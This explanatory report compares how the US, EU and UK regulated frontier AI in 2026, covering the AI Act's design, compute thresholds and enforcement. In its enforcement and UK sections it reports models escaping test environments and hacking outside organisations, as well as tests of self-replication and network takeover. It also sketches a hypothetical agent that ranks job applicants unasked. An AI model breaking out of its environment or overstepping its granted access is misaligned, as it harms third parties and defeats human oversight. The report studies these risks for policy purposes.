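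### Licensing without a licence

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group comprised around 20 companies and that the government had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, and added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July.

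Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, regards all this as licensing in practice. In his August article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime. But he argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, reached a similar conclusion in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

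"Licensing" seems a fair description of the effect, though not of the law. No law requires a developer to ask for permission, which is the best argument against the term. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory permit system that lacked support in a statute, but a court can do that only if a company sues. OpenAI was waiting less than two weeks for clearance of GPT-5.6, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. OpenAI had also just seen the government take a competitor's best model off the market.

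The table compares the federal measures aimed at the most capable models.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order | Directive of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute | Hacking ability, on a classified test | A letter to one company |
| What the developer had to do | Report and share safety tests | Nothing, but could offer early access | Cut off all foreign nationals |
| Could the public read the terms? | Yes | The order, but not the framework | No |
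| How it ended | Revoked in January 2025 | Still in force | Lifted on 30 June |

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the legal group Protect Democracy was suing to obtain information about it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, which models it covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

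The public cannot read the framework for the most powerful models in the world, whereas a Canadian department can read all 106 questions about its benefits software and anyone can calculate a New York impact ratio. This secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the June directive was part of the same dispute. They may be wrong, but the administration could have addressed their suspicion by publishing a standard and applying it to every developer.

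PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to Biden, blamed the improvisation on officials who had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts". This is a little too harsh, because government testers had worked on Fable 5. But Loesel, writing in May from a free-market perspective, also noticed that the administration was rebuilding from scratch a duty very like the one it had abolished 16 months earlier.

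### How the 2016 forecast held up

The forecast about dates has not failed yet, since it runs until 2036 and Google DeepMind's researchers do not count today's models as AGI. But it looks much less likely to hold than it did, because almost ten years remain and, as AEI notes, models like Mythos are already helping to write their successors.

The council's reasons have held up less well than the date it gave. It thought each application needed its own methods, but one general-purpose model can now translate, recognise images and write software. Such models have also passed the council's milestones for unified methods and transfer learning. The cleaning robot is a harder test because it needs a body as well as intelligence. The council had asked for milestones so that officials would have time to prepare, and Obama expected that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see general AI coming and work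 out what to do. The government first restricted frontier models less than ten years after he said this.

The council's division of AI into narrow systems and distant general ones was probably a bigger mistake than its forecast, because Mythos fit neither category. An official who planned to start preparing for dangerous general models once AGI was close would have had nothing ready in April 2026.

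The claim that near-term work would also serve the long term was about half right. Mythos posed a danger to computer security, which the council had already listed among the risks of the time. Much of the June order is about protecting computer systems such as hospital networks, which is worth doing whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

But the government also needed access to models before release, a standard for stopping one, and a lawful way to do it. Work on sentencing software or driverless cars would not have produced these. The testers who examined Fable 5's filters came from a centre that the Biden administration had set up specifically for advanced AI. The council's argument also depended on the government dealing with the smaller risks, and in 2020 the White House told agencies to hold back on those too.

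## The European Union's AI Act: a law about uses that added general-purpose models

When the Trump administration wanted Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it probably had to rely on an export law. The European Union already had a statute that covered such models, the AI Act. The Act began as a law about what people use AI for, and negotiators added most of its rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. It now regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes.

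### The 2021 design

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal in April 2021. It sorted AI systems into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the proposal required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by public authorities | A ban |
| High risk | Software that sorts CVs or scores exams | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, human oversight and a check before sale |
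| Limited risk | Chatbots and deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Nothing |

The high-risk group covered AI inside products that the EU already regulated, such as medical devices and lifts, and a list of uses in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration. A vendor of CV-ranking software, for example, would have had to test and document it before renting it to a supermarket chain. For most listed uses, the vendor could check compliance without an outside inspector.

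For decades, the EU has required manufacturers of toys and machines to state what a product is for and check it against the safety requirements for that purpose. They can then sell it in every member state. The Commission applied this method to software and classified a system's risk by its "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

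There were good reasons to regulate uses rather than techniques. The same face-matching technique can unlock a phone or pick a protester out of a crowd, so a single rule for the technique would be too strict for the first use or too weak for the second. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* also called AI a "fast evolving family of technologies". A list of techniques would have dated quickly, whereas uses such as hiring and lending will continue. A tool is also easier to test when its purpose is known, since an auditor cannot measure whether it treats women fairly without knowing what it decides about them.

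A general-purpose model has no intended purpose of this kind. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the Commission published its proposal, and could truthfully have said that the model's purpose was to produce text, which was not on the list. OpenAI would then have had no obligations for the model itself. If a vendor turned the model into a hiring tool, the vendor would have had to meet all the high-risk obligations, even though it had not chosen the training data and could not inspect it.

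### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate, dealt with the gap first. A draft from November 2021, when Slovenia chaired the talks, would have left general-purpose systems outside the law unless somebody gave them a purpose listed in it. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed instead that developers take on the duties for high-risk systems if people might use their systems for high-risk purposes.

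OpenAI objected, telling EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. That was correct under the 2021 proposal's logic, but the developer is much better placed to find and fix faults from training than the hundreds of firms that build on the model.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers kept the French idea but left the details to a later act, and they exempted developers whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses. In April 2023 more than 50 researchers and organisations, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, argued that the law should cover general-purpose AI throughout its development, and that a standard disclaimer should not free a developer from responsibility.

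Parliament went further in the position it endorsed on 14 June 2023. It added separate duties for developers of "foundation models", who would have to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their training data and register their models, whatever the models' intended use.

France had changed its mind by November 2023. In a paper circulated with Germany and Italy, it opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The three governments wanted the law to regulate applications, not the underlying technology. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were among the few European developers with a chance of competing with American ones.

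Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023, with modest duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for the most capable. The compromise kept an element of self-regulation by letting developers use a code of practice to show that they complied. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

The final text also defines AI more narrowly than the 2021 proposal did. A system has to infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The law would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging. The Dutch risk model would have counted as high-risk, because the high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to decide who gets a benefit or has to pay it back.

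### Duties for models

The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk".

Systemic risk means a danger specific to the most capable models that could seriously affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. Developers of such models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

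The Act does not mention superintelligence, but its preamble lists dangers that seem unlikely to come from a narrow system such as CV-sorting software. These include models that copy themselves and problems controlling a model that does not follow human intentions.

If a developer builds its own model into a system and sells that system, the duties for models still apply in addition to those for systems, according to the recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A large AI company selling a CV-ranking service built on its own model, for example, could have to meet both sets of duties.

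### Calculating the compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins. A language model learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change.

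training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is 63% of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. For a model with 400 billion parameters and the same amount of text:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This is more than three times the threshold. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would reach it with about 24 trillion tokens instead. California's SB 1047 would have covered neither model, because its compute threshold was ten times higher.

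The formula gives a minimum because the preamble also includes computation used for later training and for generating artificial training data. A developer whose first round of training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations could exceed the threshold by adding a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because of its abilities or the number of businesses using it, and can change the threshold without a new law.

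### What the threshold misses

Better algorithms gradually make any fixed computation threshold less useful. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that such improvements cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given ability to about a third each year. If so, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and with 4 × 10²⁴ after two years, which is well below the threshold.

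Training computation also depends on a model's design. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion for each token, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what the 400-billion-parameter model needs.

Computation used after training does not count toward the figure that determines the developer's duties. That figure stays the same if the model computes for longer before answering, or if a customer runs a thousand copies of it.

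The threshold also covers some models that are probably harmless, because a wasteful developer can use 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre one. This is a smaller problem, since the developer can contest the presumption. If the Commission uses its power to designate smaller models, the threshold seems a defensible way to decide which models deserve a closer look, though it would be a poor definition of danger.

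### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks but gives few details. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including deception, resistance to having goals changed, power-seeking, and a model improving itself or building other AI.

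A signatory has to examine what its model can do and what it tends to do. The difference matters for loss of control because a model that could disable its monitoring but never tries is less worrying than one that tries whenever the monitoring gets in the way of a task. The company must set out in advance the level of risk it considers acceptable and compare its test results with that level. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. It must also report serious incidents, within five days if a model's weights (its trained parameters) have escaped.

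This is much more than the United States had in June 2026, when no public rule specified which findings should stop a release. But the company still chooses the limit, so two developers could get the same result from the same deception test and one could release its model while the other held its model back, without either breaking its own rules.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. That would probably do more good than more wording about loss of control, because a careful definition is of little use if nobody outside the company can check whether it applies.

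### Which duties came first

The Act's duties start on different dates, and in 2026 the EU amended them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's enforcement powers over models |
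| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The Act's bans on a few uses took effect first. Duties for hiring software were central to the 2021 proposal, but they took effect 28 months after the duties for general-purpose models, which the proposal did not include.

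The high-risk duties for listed uses were originally due on 2 August 2026. Parliament adopted the omnibus on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the omnibus delayed the duties by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for regulated products, and did not roll back any duty already in force.

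The main official reason was a shortage of technical standards. The Act requires suitable data and human oversight, but a vendor needs to know how much testing is enough. European Parliament Research reports that the two standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

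For general-purpose models, the Commission relies on the Code, which experts finished in under a year. It has not requested standards for these models, although following the Code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. In this case, the bounded systems were harder to regulate. A few dozen developers make large general-purpose models, and one office in Brussels can write to all of them. High-risk uses involve a vast number of vendors and employers, and the law relies on national authorities to supervise them. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

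Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the extra time will help and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU postponed the problem without solving it. Her criticism of the delay seems right even to someone who supports the requirements. Vendors will still face the same ones in 2027, and until then a rejected applicant has to rely on older laws about discrimination and personal data.

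Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Certain organisations will have to complete the template before using such a system and send the results to a regulator. Canadian government departments have been completing similar assessments since 2019.

### The first enforcement cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model taken off the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

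Three weeks later, on 24 August, the office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered security and copyright.

The harder cases concern models that accessed outside systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing passwords and other credentials.

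These are small examples of the loss of control that the Code addresses. The Act fits them poorly because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation". Its main concepts concern placing something on the market, and a model that escapes from a laboratory may not be on the market yet.

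The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Other parts of the law support this. Developers must notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the compute threshold, which can be long before anyone buys it. The preamble exempts models used only inside a company from the ordinary duties if the use does not affect people's rights, but this exemption excludes models with systemic risk. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, although a company could argue that an escape is an accident, not a test.

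The Commission's reading fits the law's purpose better. Developers test whether a model will try to evade control before they release it, when its safeguards may be unfinished. Duties that began only at release would not cover this period. A court may still prefer the plain wording of the exemption, particularly if the penalty is 3% of a company's turnover. OpenAI could also point out that its models hacked Hugging Face before the Commission had the power to fine anyone.

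Even clear duties have not always been met. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages. Filing an incident report is one of the easiest duties in the Act, and regulators need these reports to find out whether companies are meeting the others.

OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats these cases as the Act's first enforcement test. In November the Commission asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies had changed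 since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The EU could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market.

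Withdrawal may also be less effective than it looks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has fixed the fault, or has shut the model down and is using another. He would rather regulators decide which precautions they can require in advance, such as keeping a model off the internet until the developer has solved a safety problem. This approach seems better suited to models that escape from a laboratory, because withdrawal does little about a dangerous copy that was never on the market.

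### An agent that crosses the list

Neither set of duties fits an ordinary AI agent well. Suppose the manager of a small shop gives an agent access to the shop's email, accounts and staff files, and asks it to prepare the shop for Christmas. The agent runs on a general-purpose model, and its developer sells it as an office assistant. Over one afternoon, it does five things.

| Task | On the high-risk list? |
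|---|---|
| Orders more chocolate | No |
| Answers customers' emails | No, but customers must be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Ranks 60 applicants for temporary jobs | Yes, as recruitment |
| Gives the busiest shifts to workers who are seldom late | Yes, as allocating work by personal behaviour |
| Checks whether a regular customer can be trusted with credit | Yes, as credit scoring |

The agent uses the same software for all these tasks and may switch between them within seconds. The Act's high-risk duties assume that someone knows a system's purpose before it goes on sale or into use, so that the provider can test the system for that purpose.

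If the manager deliberately uses the assistant to rank applicants, she changes its purpose and turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, which makes her its provider under the Act. From December 2027 she would have to manage its risks, document how it works and carry out the check before use, even though she has never seen how the model works internally. A supermarket chain might hire a consultant to do this, but a shopkeeper probably won't know that the duty exists.

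The outcome is less clear if the manager never mentions hiring. The agent might notice that the shop is short of staff and start sorting old applications on its own initiative. The developer did not intend this use and may have forbidden it in the terms of service. The manager did not choose it either, except by giving the agent a vague instruction and too much access. A court could hold her responsible for the result, but nobody could have done the required check beforehand, because nobody knew the system would be used for hiring.

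The duties for model developers would not fill this gap. A developer must assess whether its model could help with a cyberattack or escape human control, but it need not assess the risk of a biased shortlist in one shop. It must also give technical information to companies that build on its model, but not to a customer like the manager.

Lawmakers could treat every agent capable of a listed task as high-risk. That would be simple, but it would apply the strict high-risk rules to nearly all general-purpose agents, including those used only for shopping. The Council's 2022 position came close to this but exempted developers who disclaimed high-risk uses, and a disclaimer would not stop an agent from sorting applications.

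A better rule would apply the duty when the agent starts a listed task. The law could require developers to make their agents recognise recruitment or credit scoring, stop, and hand over to a system that has passed the checks for that use. Recognition will sometimes fail, so the agent's access should also be limited, for example by preventing an assistant from opening the job applications it would need to rank applicants. Estonia plans to limit access in this way for agents that deal with the state.

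The EU has not decided how to handle AI agents. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, was still discussing whether to make agents a work stream.

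## The United Kingdom: early attention to the most capable models

The United Kingdom had left the EU by the time the Commission proposed the AI Act, and it has no equivalent law. Since 2023 its government has told regulators to deal with uses of AI under the laws they already enforce. It has also built a government laboratory, now called the AI Security Institute, that tests the most capable models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The institute can often examine a model before its public release, but it cannot order a developer to do anything.

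### Five principles and no new law

Ministers explained their plan for regulators in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. *Governance of AI*, a later report by a parliamentary committee, lists its five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and get it put right

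Each regulator would apply these principles in its own field, so the Financial Conduct Authority would consider banks' use of AI and the Information Commissioner the use of personal data. Ministers did not put the principles into law because they feared strict rules would hold back innovation, but they said they might later require regulators to take the principles into account. In a June 2026 debate, a member of the House of Lords was still asking for AI principles "on a statutory footing" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

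This approach has one clear advantage over a law about AI. A witness who put the government's case told a parliamentary committee that existing laws apply in the same way whether a system uses AI, linear regression or another statistical method. So nobody in Britain could escape equality law by arguing that software like Robodebt's was too simple to count as AI.

The disadvantage is that a person with a complaint may not know where to take it. Suppose a woman in Leeds applies for a job at a supermarket, and its ranking software rejects her because of a disability. She may not know that software ranked her. If she suspects it, an employment tribunal can hear a discrimination claim, and the Information Commissioner can look at how the supermarket used her data, but neither is responsible for the language model that the software runs on. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for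 regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it.

### Long-term risk in an official strategy

The other line of policy began earlier, in the National AI Strategy of September 2021. In it, the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which means general AI whose goals differ from what people intended. The passage on general AI was short, and most of the strategy was about investment, skills and getting businesses to use AI. But the strategy made the Office for AI, a government unit, responsible for coordinating work on long-term risks. Estonia's taskforce had also left general AI for later, but it made nobody responsible for checking when the topic needed attention.

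After ChatGPT made the subject urgent, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up a taskforce on frontier models in 2023, and that November he hosted the first of a series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the same time.

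Britain probably took this route partly because it had the people for it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and researchers nearby had worried about superintelligence for years. A laboratory also suited a government that wanted influence over American companies without driving them away. Estonia had no such developer and could not have tested frontier models on a similar scale.

### What the institute can find out

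A sector regulator usually encounters a model as part of a finished product that customers already use. The Financial Conduct Authority can ask a bank how its chatbot treats borrowers, but it has little reason to ask whether the underlying model could break into the bank's network. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British regulators also lack the power to test AI systems before release.

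The institute looks for dangers that don't belong to any one sector. In April 2025 it published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. *RepliBench* divides self-copying into four abilities: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The researchers wrote 65 tasks in 20 groups and tested five frontier models on them.

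The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in nine of them on the hardest versions. The models could, for example, rent computers from cloud companies, but they had trouble passing identity checks. The researchers concluded that the models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

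The scoring is more generous than it may look. If *p* is the chance of success on one try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

This reaches 50% when *p* is about 6.7%, so a model can get credit for a task it fails more than nine times out of ten. That is reasonable for a danger where one success might be enough, but a model trying to escape would have to succeed at several of these tasks in a row, and a failed attempt might alert somebody.

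The institute tests whether models can carry out whole sequences of hacking steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a test in which seven models attacked a simulated company network that could be taken over in 32 steps. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. The EU's compute threshold would not reflect this improvement, because it counts only the compute used in training.

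In April 2026 the institute tested Mythos, the Anthropic model that later alarmed Washington, on the same network. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. No defenders were watching the network, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-run bank. But it suggests that a small firm with poor security would be vulnerable, which no sector regulator was in a position to find out.

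### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the laboratory the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would no longer study bias or freedom of speech, although it had reported racial bias in an image generator a year earlier.

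The institute continued to work on loss of control after the name change, and *RepliBench* came out two months later. But it gave up most of its connection with the harms that people in Britain were already complaining about.

Dropping bias from the institute's work was a mistake if it left no public body testing general-purpose models for bias before release, since thousands of firms may build on the same model. But the institute would probably not have caught the worst problems in government software, because it tests frontier models that others have built. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in its own model for selecting benefit claims for fraud checks. A duty like Canada's, to assess such a system and publish the result before launch, would have helped claimants more.

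### Findings without powers

The institute is a research organisation inside a government department, according to the page that carries de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Developers choose whether to give it access. In October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out its views on the controls that developers most urgently need. It added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

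Suppose the institute finds, a week before launch, that a new model can take over a network even when defenders are watching, but the developer runs its own tests and disagrees. The institute can argue with the company and warn ministers, who can call the chief executive. Britain has no rule on frontier AI that the company would break by releasing the model anyway. The European Commission could take the model off the market, and the American government at least found an export law to use against Anthropic.

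The institute's lack of powers has some advantages. A company may show unfinished work more readily to researchers who cannot fine it, and the institute's access to models before release has depended on that trust. The institute also competes with developers for staff, who may prefer working in a laboratory to working in an inspectorate. Parliament could keep the institute as it is and give the powers to a separate regulator. Companies might still become more guarded if they knew a bad result would go straight to the regulator, but access has little value if companies withdraw it when they dislike the findings.

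The public's knowledge also depends on the developers. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript in which Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, which has become one of the main critics of the voluntary system.

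### Two committees and two kinds of law

By the autumn of 2026 two parliamentary committees wanted legislation, for different reasons. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the Lords, called for an AI bill. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) dealt mostly with harm AI was already doing to people, including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and face recognition in public places without consent.

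The committee objected to developers who pass liability on to the firms using their systems, since those firms often know less and can do less to prevent harm. New York's hiring law has the same weakness. The committee also wrote that having a human in the loop is not by itself meaningful human involvement, as the Dutch childcare case showed, where officials did check the claims. It wanted a single regulator, outright bans on some uses and prior approval for others. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions.

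Much of this resembles the EU's AI Act, which places stricter duties on riskier systems, so Britain could face the same shortage of technical standards that delayed the EU's duties for hiring software. The case for giving rejected applicants a regulator to complain to is stronger, because it does not depend on first agreeing how much testing is enough.

Ministers owed the committee a reply by 14 November but missed the deadline. Campaigners and experts complained about this in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which said the government's approach "systematically overlooks" human rights. The reply came on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government's position on present harms was therefore largely the same as in 2023.

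Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was more worried about frontier models. It started its inquiry in October with evidence from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praised the institute but identified ten gaps in the framework around it. Britain had not defined which risks were acceptable. The government had no legal right of access to models and no power to stop a release, and developers did not have to report incidents. The committee also wanted controls on models that companies train and use internally, which could escape long before launch.

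The table compares what the two committees proposed with the international agreement that Prime Minister Andy Burnham outlined at the end of November.

| | Human rights committee | Business committee | Burnham's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Prior approval for some high-risk systems | Legal right of access to models, and independent checks of safety claims | Independent experts can check developers |
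| Disclosure | When and how AI affects people | Incidents | Risks and incidents |
| Stopping a system | Bans on some uses, and a regulator with penalties | Power to restrict or halt release | People can step in, by means not yet specified |
| People already harmed | Better ways to challenge decisions | Clearer liability and redress | Nothing specific |

The two sets of critics made compatible demands. The human rights committee wanted duties for developers as well as users, and the business committee's proposals included redress and a framework of digital rights. But a short bill could easily satisfy only one set of critics. For example, a power to inspect frontier models might help stop one from copying itself out of a laboratory, but it would not help a prisoner who had been misclassified by a simple scoring program and needed a right to challenge the score.

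Attention to general AI is probably not the reason Britain has no law on present harms. Ministers decided against new legislation in March 2023, before the institute existed, to encourage innovation. Britain has no law on frontier models either. Ministers have been promising one since 2024 without introducing a bill, as Heaton (2026) notes in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*. In September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to Byrne that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

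### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, first said in September that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global agreement on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). He went much further on 30 November, when he gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister.

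He read out parts of a letter in which the institute's directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage, in which the directors say there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

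This is close to the intelligence explosion that the Obama White House considered in 2016 and set aside. Burnham called it a "dangerous tipping point" and said that humans must always keep control over AI systems. He also credited Sunak, from the rival Conservative party, with creating the institute. This letter may be the institute's most important product so far. A prime minister with no technical background got a warning from public employees who had tested the models for three years, so he did not have to rely on the companies selling them.

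The agreement he wants is called the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

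Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the AI companies. That would be a big improvement on testing a finished model for a few weeks, since several of the incidents of 2026 happened during development. The guardrails are otherwise still vague, and don't specify the level of risk at which a company must stop or who would decide that it had been reached. The institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

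Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at a summit in November 2027. Business Quarter reports that, when asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that international principles should come first. This order is defensible because companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and a strict law in one medium-sized market might lead them to release those models elsewhere. An agreement that included both countries would cover far more of the danger than a British law.

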